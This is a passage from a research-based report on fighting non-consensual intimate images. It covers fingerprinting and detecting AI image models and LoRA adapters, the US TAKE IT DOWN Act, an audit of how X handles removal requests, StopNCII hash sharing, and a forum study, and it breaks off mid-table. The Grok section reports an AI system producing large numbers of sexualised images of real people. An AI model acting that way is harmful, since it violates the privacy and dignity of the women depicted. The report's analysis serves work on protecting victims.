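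The correction only partly solves the problem, because separately trained models really do come to process text in similar ways. Seven base models with no shared ancestry had an average similarity of 0.69 after the correction. When Tang and colleagues replaced the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so most of the models had grown more alike through training. A higher threshold would not cleanly separate related pairs from unrelated ones either, because one small Qwen model was closer to a base model from another Qwen generation, classed as unrelated in the test, than to its own chat version.

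The parameter-based methods had the opposite weakness. They never matched unrelated models, but they failed to recognise models after extensive retraining. Versions of Llama-2-7b trained on up to 1.8 billion more tokens (fragments of text) still scored above 0.99 on both methods, PCS and ICS. After 500 billion more tokens, PCS fell to 0.53 and ICS to 0.02. For versions of the same model pruned to 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights, PCS was even lower, at 0.02 to 0.03, while ICS was between 0.29 and 0.57.

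TrFP follows the list of internal numbers, h, that a model holds after each layer as it processes a text. For layer l it computes

ρ = ‖h(l + 1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of the list as a vector. This is the size of the change that the layer makes, relative to what it received. TrFP also records how ρ changes from one layer to the next and how far h has moved from its starting point. All three measurements use only lengths, so reordering the units leaves them unchanged. The average scores between source models and their altered versions were close to 1.00 for fine-tuning, 0.91 for pruning, 0.88 for quantisation and 0.81 for merging.

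Those are good results, but they come from the method's inventors and cover only seven families of language models. Image models, which matter most for NCII, have a different structure. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reviews fingerprints for both kinds of model and concludes that nobody has studied their reliability at scale.

A high similarity score may also indicate a common maker rather than a copy. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares models by looking for groups of units that become active together, using only 10 samples of text. Chat versions of two models scored about 0.95 against their base models. But models of different sizes from the same family, such as Qwen's 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, also show strongly matching activity. This helps a developer who suspects that someone has enlarged a stolen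 model, but a hub trying to remove only the larger Qwen model might also flag the smaller one.

### Ancestry does not prove harm

Even a perfect fingerprint of this kind would reveal only where a model came from. In tests by He and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-7B matched its chat version at 1.00, its mathematics version at 0.99 and its programming version at 0.97. A fine-tune trained to ignore every safeguard would probably match just as well. If a hub blocked every model that resembled that fine-tune, it would also block the mathematics and programming versions.

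The better a model fingerprint survives fine-tuning, the less useful it is for distinguishing one fine-tuned version from another. Perceptual hashes of images have much less of this problem, because two different photographs of the same woman usually have very different hashes.

Mai and colleagues distinguish between using fingerprints to trace a model's heritage and using them to recognise a particular malicious model after someone has altered it. A hub needs to know a model's heritage if the base model itself is dangerous, for example because it contains detailed knowledge of how to make a weapon. A descendant trained to translate Icelandic may still contain that knowledge, so the hub has a reason to examine or remove it. If the recall concerns a single harmful fine-tune, heritage only narrows the search, and for a popular base model it may leave thousands of candidates.

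A model's harmfulness may also depend on what people combine it with. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general tool for filling in parts of a picture, used with an adapter that reproduces one person's appearance. Neither file produces intimate images of that person by itself, but together they can. In England and Wales, the new offences cover image generators made with the intention of producing abusive images, and a fingerprint cannot show what the maker intended.

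### Matching LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter contains only changes to a base model, so a fingerprint of the base model's weights will not identify the adapter. A SHA-256 hash can identify an unaltered copy of an adapter. But if someone trains a new adapter on the same photographs, its weights and hash will be different, because training starts from different random numbers and usually takes the pictures in a different order. The new adapter still does the same harm to the woman in the photographs.

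This affects a large share of the harmful models in circulation. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 864 of 1,451 sexually explicit models users shared on one forum were adapters for a specific person.

Mai and colleagues find no equivalent of perceptual hashing for models that target a particular victim. A moderator could generate pictures with a suspicious adapter and compare them with the victim's photograph, but that risks making new intimate images of her. Descriptions are also unreliable. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 21% of 63,288 image adapters from a large hub had detailed training records, and uploaders control what the descriptions contain.

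Africa and colleagues, who mostly work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore tried to read an adapter's subject from its weights. In a simplified picture, an adapter trained on one subject makes the change

ΔW = γwaᵀ

to a matrix in the base model. Here a is the cue that activates the adapter, w is the direction in which it pushes the model's internal numbers, and γ is the strength of the push. The researchers extract w from 16 matrices in the base model Stable Diffusion 1.5, join the results into a list of 12,480 numbers and train a simple classifier on such lists. They never have to generate a picture.

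The researchers could not lawfully make adapters that produce child sexual abuse material, so they trained the classifier on harmless ones and used the apparent age of people in ordinary portraits as a stand-in. The classifier separated adapters for children, young people and adults with a score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. Quantising the adapters to 4 bits lowered the score only to 0.990. When given 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, the classifier assigned none to an age group with more than 70% confidence.

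The method comes closer than SHA-256 to catching a retrained adapter, because it usually matched adapters with similar subjects even though each was trained on its own pictures with its own settings. An adapter and the one with the most similar list belonged to the same category, out of seven, 89.6% of the time. The categories were broad, such as birds and scenes, and the experiment did not attempt the much harder task of recognising one woman among millions. Each base model also needs its own classifier, and success with harmless portraits doesn't guarantee success with abusive material.

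*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) tested a related method under more realistic conditions. The method feeds random noise into a model with the adapter attached and measures the internal response. The tests included real adapters for child sexual abuse material, which the researchers accessed through authorised bodies, and the method reliably detected them. In a comparison by Africa and colleagues, the noise method did slightly better than reading the weights across seven categories (0.986 against 0.976) and slightly worse on age (0.967 against 0.993). Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. Unlike reading the weights, the noise method requires running the model on a graphics processor.

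Both methods detect a type of content rather than a particular victim. Mai and colleagues see a possible solution in research that partly reconstructed training pictures from an adapter's weights. If that works reliably, a hub might be able to compare an ordinary photograph of a victim directly with the weights, but this is only a proposal so far.

### False matches on a hub with millions of files

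The security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face by April 2025, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. At that scale, even an error rate too small to show up in a laboratory test could produce many false matches. TrFP made no false matches in 672 comparisons, but that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3 in 672, or 0.45%. Across 4.47 million versions, this would mean up to about 20,000 false matches for each banned model. The uncertainty is larger still, because the 672 comparisons involve only seven families and so are not independent.

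Short fingerprints can match by chance. If the eight numbers used by He and colleagues varied at random, unrelated models would score above 0.9 in about one of every 3,000 comparisons, producing roughly 1,500 false matches across the same collection.

A moderator can usually dismiss a false match between two photographs at a glance. To rule out a false match between models, someone has to compare the files in detail or run them, and running a suspected generator of child abuse images may itself be illegal. If a hub removes a model before checking the match, it may break software that downloads the model automatically. The hub could reduce the checking by using a compact fingerprint to pick out candidates and then comparing their weights directly with PCS or ICS, which made no false matches in tests by Tang and colleagues. But the second step would miss some true descendants that had been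 heavily pruned or retrained.

If hubs shared a list of PCS fingerprints, they would distribute the models they were trying to block, because a PCS fingerprint is practically the model itself. The smaller fingerprints avoid this.

### Whether hubs screen uploads

Hugging Face already checks files for malicious software on a large scale. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a scanner checks every file whenever someone changes a repository. VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects reports on dangerous files, announced in October 2025 that its results would also appear on the hub. Hugging Face looks up each file's hash in VirusTotal's database. The same method could find exact copies of banned models if somebody supplied a list of their hashes.

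At least two companies have reported doing something similar for child safety. Thorn, a child protection charity, publishes progress reports from AI companies that have signed up to its safety principles (Thorn, 2025). In July 2024 the model hub Civitai reported that it kept an internal database of hashes to stop people re-uploading models it had removed for breaking its child safety rules. Three months later Invoke, which makes image-generation software, reported using Thorn's hash list to block problematic models. Thorn did not verify either statement, and neither company reported how many altered copies it caught.

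As of January 2025, Civitai had yet to start checking new models before hosting them, according to Thorn. Mai and colleagues (November 2026) treat reliable screening of uploads for abusive models as an unsolved research problem. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that people can defeat current fingerprinting methods with some effort, but still recommend them because they make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators trace a model after an incident.

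## Removal notices and the 48-hour rule

When an image is not on any hash list, the person shown or someone acting for her has to find it and ask the site to delete it. Until May 2026, US federal law gave websites little reason to comply with an adult's request unless she could frame it as a copyright complaint.

### From discovery to removal

Suppose a man posts a nude photograph of his former partner on a social network. She cannot ask anyone to remove it until she knows it is there. According to *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), she may come across it in a web search or hear about it from a friend or a stranger. Some victims pay for help, which carries its own risks. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) sued the operator of a service for sextortion victims, alleging that it misled customers into believing it would identify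 the criminals and stop the attacks.

Next she needs a way to contact the site, which may have a reporting form, only an email address, or no contact details at all. If there is a form, she may have to choose between reporting a breach of the site's own rules and claiming copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that film and music companies use against pirated copies. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so she can use the DMCA for a selfie but not for a picture her partner took. A copyright notice also requires her full name and address, which X (formerly Twitter) passes on to the user who posted the picture. A woman hiding from a violent partner might reasonably decide not to send one.

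After sending a notice, the victim waits days, weeks or months, and some images stay up for years. Even a successful notice may remove only one copy. In a trial before their main experiment, Qiwei and colleagues posted the same picture twice on X and reported one of the posts. The other post stayed up, even when the same account had made both.

### The audit of X

The main experiment, in 2024, compared the two kinds of report. The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, used AI to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They checked with face recognition and reverse image searches that the pictures resembled no real person. They then posted all five pictures on X from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They reported the posts of five accounts as copyright violations and those of the other five as non-consensual nudity. The sender of a copyright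 report claimed to own the picture's copyright, while the sender of a nudity report said she was the woman shown. Both asked X to remove the picture immediately.

| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | No removals |
| Action against the posting accounts | X temporarily suspended all five | None |

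X did not respond to the nudity reports, although its own rules ban non-consensual nudity and call for the permanent suspension of anyone who originally posts it. A moderator could not have verified either the nudity claim or the copyright claim just by looking at the picture. X acted on the copyright claim, which was the one backed by federal law. A host that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection against lawsuits over its users' infringements. For most other claims about users' posts, Section 230 of the Communications Act protects the host whether or not it removes the posts.

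A difference of 25 to 0 is too large to be chance, but the audit is weaker evidence of how often X removed real NCII. It covered one platform and 50 posts over about four weeks. X also handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the reported copies of a picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 reports were not independent tests. All the pictures showed young white women, and the new accounts had so few followers that the average post had eight views in three weeks.

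The two kinds of report differed in more than their legal basis. The copyright message was longer, because X had asked for more information after receiving a short one in an earlier trial. The nudity form required official identification, and an invented woman has no genuine identification. A failed identity check might explain why X left the pictures up, but it would not explain why X never replied.

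### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

Qiwei and colleagues concluded that victims needed a dedicated federal law, and Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) became law in May 2025. Its criminal provisions took effect at once, with up to two years in prison for publishing NCII of an adult and up to three if the victim is a minor. Section 3 gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process.

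The duty applies to any website, online service or app that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for user-generated content. It also applies to any that regularly publishes or hosts NCII as part of its business. Broadband providers and email are exempt, as are sites that mainly show content chosen by the operator, unless they are in the business of hosting NCII. The Act does not exempt small platforms or encrypted messaging, and the FTC lists messaging and gaming platforms among those covered. But the Act does not define "publish". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a court could decide that sending a picture to one person in a direct message does not count.

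A valid request must be in writing and contain four things:

- the signature, physical or electronic, of the person shown or of someone authorised to act for her
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information
- contact details

The Act doesn't require the person depicted to own the image's copyright or to provide a street address or official identification. Once a platform receives a removal request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

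The Act defines neither "known" nor "identical". On a narrow reading, a platform could search only for files with the same cryptographic hash and ignore cropped or recompressed copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, calls the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear and suggests perceptual hashing as one way to find altered copies. The FTC's guidance is stricter than the Act. According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, platforms must find and remove duplicates, and should consider using hashes to stop removed images from reappearing.

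The Act itself does not require platforms to block later uploads (stay-down). Someone who posts an altered copy after each removal could therefore keep a picture online almost continuously. If the platform took the full 48 hours each time, the victim would have to send about 15 requests a month.

Forty-eight hours is also a long time on social media. Qiwei and colleagues cite research showing that online content peaks within 30 hours. The 48 hours begin only when the platform receives a valid request. Georgia Harrison's video had been online for at least a month before a fan told her about it, so a site could have left it up for a month and two days without breaking such a rule.

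Still, a platform that ignores 25 valid requests could now owe about $1.3 million, because the FTC (2026) puts civil penalties at up to $53,088 per violation.

### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. The FTC began enforcement on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms (FTC, 2026). According to Orrick, the agency sent warning letters the next day to a dozen unnamed companies that appeared not to be complying, but it did not formally find that any had broken the law. Inside Privacy counts one conviction and two arrests under the criminal part of the Act. On 23 September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells victims what to do if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline.

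A warning letter may persuade a company to comply, but none of these steps shows how many requests platforms receive or how many they answer in time. Repeating the Michigan audit would be a more direct test, since federal law now backs nudity reports too. The new audit would be harder to design than the first, because the Act protects only identifiable people and the sender must state in good faith that the image is not consensual.

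If the FTC sued a platform, the platform would have at least two arguments. It could invoke Section 230, since the Act does not address how the two laws interact. It could also argue that the removal duty does not cover deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service points out that the criminal part of the Act treats real images and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The FTC says the duty covers both. The Act's definitions support the agency, because they describe a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

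### Images made by Grok on X

X now both hosts such images and provides a tool for making them. Its users can ask Grok, an AI system made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit a photograph in a public reply. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, published by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, gives an estimate that Grok produced three million sexualised images in eleven days around the start of 2026, or about 190 a minute.

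X restricted the feature in January 2026. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) measured how often Grok still made sexualised images of real people after that. The researchers collected about two million public conversations between 19 February and 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely cases, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person shown lowers the figure to 2.94%.

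The study did not measure removal. It did not record victims' reports or how long images stayed online, and its data end almost two months before the 48-hour duty began. The researchers could not open the images in another 1,436 conversations, but users or X's moderators may have deleted them, so the figure is not a removal rate. Fontana and colleagues also cite newer research by Qiwei and others, which found that platforms' reporting processes for victims are often opaque, hostile and ineffective.

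Many of the images that Fontana and colleagues counted may also fall outside the Act. The Act covers only images that show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. The study's wider definition included images that dressed someone in a more revealing or fetishised outfit. If Grok edited a woman's photograph to put her in a bikini, she could complain under X's own rules but could not rely on the 48-hour deadline.

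Each notice also covers only one picture, but nine users accounted for 20.3% of the confirmed cases. Suspending those nine might have prevented more images than sending many individual notices, at least until they opened new accounts.

### False notices and over-removal

A law that penalizes platforms for keeping an image but not for deleting it may lead them to delete lawful images as well. The DMCA has the same problem, but it gives uploaders some protection that the new Act lacks.

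| | DMCA | TAKE IT DOWN Act, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send a notice | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown or someone she authorises |
| Deadline | Prompt removal, with no fixed number of hours | 48 hours |
| Uploader's right to object | A counter-notice, which can lead the host to restore the material | None |
| Penalty for a knowingly false notice | The sender can be liable for damages | None in this section |
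| Protection for the host | Depends on removing material after a valid notice | Covers good-faith removal even if the image turns out to be lawful |

If a doubtful request has only a 10% chance of being valid, and the FTC would penalise one wrongful refusal in a hundred, refusing it would cost the platform about $53 on average (0.1 × 0.01 × $53,088). Deleting the user's post without a careful review usually costs far less.

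The removal duty in Section 3 also covers more images than the criminal offense does. For images of adults, the offense excludes matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. Section 3 does not repeat those exclusions in full, so someone could try to have a newsworthy picture of a politician removed, or pose as a pornographic performer to get her lawful work deleted.

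The Michigan audit incidentally tested false notices. X removed all 25 posts reported in copyright claims from invented people with randomly chosen addresses. The claims covered AI-made pictures, which US law generally does not protect. Although the DMCA penalizes false claims, X evidently did not suspect these. Nobody had an interest in contesting the removals, so the audit does not show how well counter-notices work.

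Supporters of the Act answer that it is narrow. In a memorandum to members of the House of Representatives, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, former Justice Department official Bond (2025) calls the law constitutional and targeted. It covers only intimate images of identifiable people, and the sender has to sign the request. It protects a platform for removing an image only if the platform acts in good faith and the facts make unlawful publication apparent. The highest courts of six states have also upheld laws against NCII against defendants' free speech challenges. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the main difference between those laws and the federal Act is that they lack a similar removal process, so the rulings do not settle whether that process is constitutional.

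A better reply is that wrongly leaving an image up does more harm than wrongly removing one. A platform can restore a lawful picture it deleted by mistake, but it cannot get back the copies people make while it considers a request. That justifies removing images quickly but not denying uploaders an appeal, because the platform could keep the picture hidden until it decided the appeal.

### Whether a model file is a "visual depiction"

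A woman who finds a LoRA adapter of herself on a model hub can use the Act against the file itself only if the file counts as an "intimate visual depiction". The Act takes its definition of that term from the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a 2022 provision that lets victims sue. That provision takes its definition of "visual depiction" from the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, which Congress wrote for child abuse cases. That definition includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image".

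On its own, the phrase about stored data could describe an image model, since a model, like a photo file, is a set of numbers that software can turn into a picture. But a photo file always gives the same picture, whereas an image model needs a prompt and a random starting point, and can produce a landscape as easily as a nude. The depiction must also show the body of an identifiable person, and a general image model doesn't depict anyone in particular. Congress added the words about stored data in 1996, long before today's image generators existed.

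An adapter for one woman comes closer, because its purpose is to reproduce her likeness. But it can't produce images without a base model, and its maker may have trained it only on clothed photographs of her. The nudity in the output would then come from what the base model learned from pictures of other people.

The argument is stronger if a model has memorised a real abusive image closely enough to reproduce it. Tech Policy Press' *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* argues that weights can in effect contain duplicates of such images. Someone would probably have to extract the image from the model to prove this in a particular case. The more natural reading is still that the Act covers the pictures a model produces but not the model file.

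### Legal incentives for model hubs

Model pages often display sample pictures, and a victim could use the Act to have intimate pictures of herself removed from one if the hub counts as a covered platform. The hub hosts files that users upload, but the Act's examples of user-generated content are messages, videos, images, games and audio files. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Take It Down Act*, think coverage applies to each service separately, so a hub's picture gallery might qualify even if its file storage did not. The FTC has also prepared a warning letter, with "nudify" in its file name, that treats the recipient as a covered platform. That suggests the agency is willing to apply the Act to image-making services as well as social networks.

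Even if the Act covers a hub, the hub could delete the sample pictures and leave the adapter downloadable. Its duty to remove the adapter would then come mainly from its own rules, much as X's duty to remove non-consensual nudity did in 2024. Some hubs may enforce their rules far better than X did, but the audit is a reason not to rely on a written policy, since X had one and the researchers' reports under it achieved nothing. Developers can sometimes use copyright against copies of their models, as Meta did with its leaked LLaMA weights, but a victim does not own the copyright in a stranger's adapter.

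A 48-hour rule for model files would give hubs a stronger incentive to remove recalled models, but its wording would matter even more than it does for images. If the rule covered only "known identical copies", hubs could comply easily by matching SHA-256 hashes, but every altered version would be missed. A rule that covered all descendants could require hubs to remove thousands of harmless models.

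False notices could also do more damage on a hub. A competitor might report a popular model to cut off the businesses that rely on it. A right to object and a penalty for knowingly false notices would therefore be worth including from the start. The hub could suspend downloads during a short review instead of deleting the files, although this would still disrupt some users.

The Act also depends on a victim who can recognise herself and complain. That could work for an adapter that generates images of one woman, but a text model that gives instructions for making a weapon does not depict anyone who could complain. A law for such models would have to say who can send a notice, perhaps the developer or a regulator, and what evidence of danger the notice must contain.

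Legislators could instead ban the tools directly, but such laws also raise free speech objections. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A court can examine a single intimate picture, but a general image model has many lawful uses, so a ban on models would need a much more careful definition of what it prohibits.

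## Platforms that share hash lists and sites that stay outside

A removal notice covers one site, so a woman whose picture is on ten sites has to send ten notices. A shared hash list can spare her most of that work, because she submits a hash once and every company that uses the list can look for the picture. But a list helps only on the sites that use it, and some of the sites that hold the most NCII ignore both lists and notices.

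### From the victim's phone to a partner's moderators

A StopNCII user can hash up to 20 files at a time on her own device. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, she then needs a case number and a PIN to check on the case or withdraw it. StopNCII keeps no account for her, so it can't recover the number or PIN if she loses it.

StopNCII sends the hashes to its partner companies, including any that join later. Reddit said in a statement for SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online* that it regularly copies the StopNCII list into its own database and compares live uploads with it. After a partner reviews a match, the user's case page shows whether that partner has blocked the picture. If the user withdraws the case, partners that already know of the picture may continue to block it.

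Nobody checks a StopNCII hash before the partners receive it. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) therefore advises companies to have people review a larger share of matches when the hashes are unverified, or when they set their software to catch as many copies as possible. A company with good evidence that its matches are accurate can review fewer of them, particularly if waiting for a reviewer would delay removal.

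### Which companies take part

In November 2025, four years after the launch, SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) gave a total of 2 million images and more than 785,000 cases. It listed 17 partner services:

- Social networks and messaging: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Reddit, Snap, X and Bluesky
- Pornography, subscription and adult advertising sites: Aylo (the owner of Pornhub), OnlyFans, PlayHouse, RedGIFs, Patreon, Vivastreet and F2F
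- Search and links: Microsoft Bing and the link-shortening service Bitly

Three of the 17 platforms on the list belong to Meta, so the list represents 15 companies. X was not on the list a year earlier. In the 2024 Michigan audit, it ignored all 25 reports of non-consensual nudity. Shared hashes at least let it find such pictures without handling a report from each victim.

Google announced in September 2025 that it would join StopNCII. The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025) reports that Google was still testing the system and expected to start using the hashes "over the next few months". Critics thought this was slow because StopNCII had launched in late 2021 and Bing had joined a year before Google. Google was still not on the November list.

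A search engine can hide a picture even when the site hosting it refuses to delete it. The picture stays online, but someone who searches for the victim's name is less likely to find it.

Partners can also drop out. The dating app Bumble joined in December 2022, according to The Star, but was not on the 2024 or 2025 list. The work required is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large company. The chief executive of OnlyFans told the Women and Equalities Committee in 2024 that the first phase had taken about 80 hours of engineering work and upkeep took four or five hours a month.

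### AI-made images

StopNCII's *FAQ* says that the service accepts deepfakes. David Wright of SWGfL, which runs StopNCII, confirmed in a September announcement by Ofcom (2026) that users can hash AI-made images. Engadget wrote in 2025 that the service doesn't work for such images, but it was probably either mistaken or referring to the many victims who never obtain a copy of the fake to hash.

Other victims don't know whether a picture exists. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* quotes Zoe, who is in touch with women who were drugged and raped and now feel they must search the internet for pictures of themselves.

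Platforms could fill part of this gap by contributing hashes themselves. Meta said in November 2025 that it would soon start sharing hashes of the NCII it had removed from its apps. If Instagram deleted a deepfake after a stranger reported it, other partners could block the same file before the woman shown knew it existed.

### Hashes created and images blocked

The figure of 2 million may count hashes rather than distinct images. SWGfL describes it as the number of images that StopNCII is "being used to protect", but the total a year earlier, 1 million, was a count of hashes that users had created. A hash is counted even if nobody ever tries to post the picture, and many users create one because a former partner has only threatened to post it. One photograph can also produce several hashes if the user submits edited versions.

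The number of confirmed matches is more informative. SWGfL reports that partners had confirmed 37,772 matches by August 2025, when the list held about 1.85 million hashes. That is about one match for every 49 hashes, but the ratio doesn't measure how often the system fails, because most of the pictures may never have been uploaded to a partner's site.

Partners also seem to count different things. Microsoft had acted on 268,899 images in Bing by August 2024, about seven times the number of matches that all partners together had confirmed a year later. A search engine can find one picture on hundreds of pages, which may explain much of the difference, and some partners may not report their matches to StopNCII.

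Measuring how well the list works would require knowing how often people tried to upload a listed picture and what share of those attempts the software caught, but nobody can count the altered copies it missed. The number of files that partners checked would be a simpler figure. IWF's *How We Work With Companies* gives files checked and matches for its child abuse matching service, but SWGfL's totals for StopNCII include no equivalent. A shared list of recalled models would need the same figures, because the number of models on it would not show whether hubs had blocked any uploads.

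### Take It Down

StopNCII turns away anyone who was under 18 in the picture and directs them to Take It Down, a free service run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The service is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which came two years later. When NCMEC launched the service in 2023, it named Facebook, Instagram, Pornhub's owner, OnlyFans and the social app Yubo as the first participants.

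Take It Down also computes hashes on the user's own device. It accepts AI-generated images, as Ortutay reported for the Associated Press. NCMEC promises less than StopNCII does, saying only that platforms "may scan" their public or unencrypted services. Because users are anonymous, NCMEC cannot tell them whether a platform found a match.

### Ofcom and hash matching in the UK

Until 2026, companies joined these schemes voluntarily. In May 2026, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) confirmed that the regulator would recommend that certain services use hash matching for intimate images, with a database "equivalent to or better than" StopNCII. The recommendation took effect on 30 September.

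The steps in Ofcom's codes fall slightly short of legal requirements. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* calls them "not mandatory in themselves", since the binding duties are in the Online Safety Act. A company may use another method, but Ofcom expects it to prove that the method is equally effective, and a company that fails in its duties can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Few large platforms will want to prove that another method works as well when a free-standing list already exists.

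Ofcom began with adult sites and messaging services, which it considers most at risk. By 26 October 2026 it had contacted 25 high-risk services, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several were adopting StopNCII, while several others had instead blocked visitors from the UK. Ofcom had also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name.

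Blocking UK visitors may satisfy the regulator, but it does little for a British victim whose pictures remain available to everyone else.

### The Revenge Porn Helpline's removal record

The Revenge Porn Helpline contacts each host separately, so its figures show how often persistent requests succeed. SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2024* counts more than 412,000 images reported since 2015 and 387,000 removed, or about 94%. The removal rate was 90.9% in 2024 and back above 94% in 2025. SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) shows that the helpline also reported about a third more images in 2025 than the 15,518 it reported in 2024. The rate may have risen because the helpline became more effective, or because more of the images were on cooperative sites.

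Those totals leave about 25,000 images online. New Law Journal's *Calls for legislation on intimate image abuse* (2025) summarises the Women and Equalities Committee's findings that images the helpline cannot remove are often on sites based overseas, including some dedicated to this kind of abuse. If such a site has already ignored repeated notices, sending another is unlikely to work.

In the UK, internet companies can also block access to a page containing child abuse images or terrorist material if its host refuses to delete it. Mortimer explains that this did not extend to NCII because of its legal status. The government at first rejected almost all of the committee's recommendations. In *Government's refusal to act on image-based sexual abuse a devastating letdown*, the End Violence Against Women Coalition objected that Ofcom cannot take down individual images either.

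Campaigners and members of the House of Lords then won changes to the Crime and Policing Act 2026. According to Mortimer, the Act mandates hashing NCII and sharing the hashes across the industry. It also creates a register of confirmed NCII and requires an evaluation of how best to remove the images on it. SWGfL proposed that a regulator oversee the register and that the same protection apply on every platform. That would help with companies that have been slow to join StopNCII, but it would make less difference to foreign sites that already disregard the law, unless internet providers also used the register to block pages.

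### Three sites with different attitudes to removal

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied how three forums hosting AI-made NCII handle removal requests. They name only 4chan, an anonymous forum that is already widely known, and call the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

Website A does not appear to honour copyright notices or requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and it has no formal way to ask for removal. Website B publishes contact details and keeps a list of more than 700 performers, publishers and sites that have asked it not to host their material. 4chan explains how to send copyright and TAKE IT DOWN requests, but its posts disappear within days, often before a request could take effect. By then other users may have saved the pictures.

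A hash list could in principle help on Website B or 4chan if they agreed to use it. On Website A, outsiders would have to act against the companies that keep the site running. The closure of MrDeepfakes is a test of what that achieves.

### The vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes

The House vote on 28 April 2025 made the TAKE IT DOWN Act almost certain to become law, because President Trump had already said he would sign it. MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May after losing a service provider, though it is not certain that the vote caused the provider to leave.

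Together, the two events could have reduced AI-made NCII elsewhere by frightening people who post or host it. They could also have sent MrDeepfakes' users to other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one intervention and measured weekly activity on the three forums from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote.

The number of posts on a forum may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the vote, so the researchers used a method called a synthetic control to estimate how many posts the AI section would have had without the vote. Each forum has many sections for other kinds of pornography, which the vote should have affected less. The method finds a weighted average of those sections that closely followed the AI section before the vote, then uses the same weights to make the estimate for the period afterwards.

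Take an invented forum with two comparison sections. The method gives the first a weight of 0.75 and the second a weight of 0.25.

| Week | First section | Second section | Weighted average | AI section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before) | 80 posts | 160 posts | 100 posts | 100 posts |
| 2 (before) | 90 posts | 170 posts | 110 posts | 110 posts |
| 3 (before) | 100 posts | 180 posts | 120 posts | 120 posts |
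| 4 (after) | 104 posts | 188 posts | 125 posts | 160 posts |

The average matches the AI section perfectly for three weeks. In week 4 it predicts 125 posts, and the AI section gets 160, a gap of 35. In general, if Y(t) is the number of posts in the AI section in week t and X₁(t), X₂(t) and so on are the numbers in the other sections, then

gap(t) = Y(t) − [w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + …]

where none of the weights w is negative and they add up to 1.

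A gap could arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as though the vote had targeted that section. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the vote by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means that the section followed its estimate well before the vote and then departed from it. If the AI section has the highest ratio of N sections, the p-value is 1/N, the chance that it would rank first if all N were equally likely to.

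The p-value can't be lower than 1/N, where N is the number of usable sections, however large the effect is. 4chan had only ten usable sections, so its lowest possible p-value was 0.100, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro still count a result as significant if it has the lowest possible p-value.

### Results on the three forums

| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value | Minimum possible p-value |
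|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | New contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
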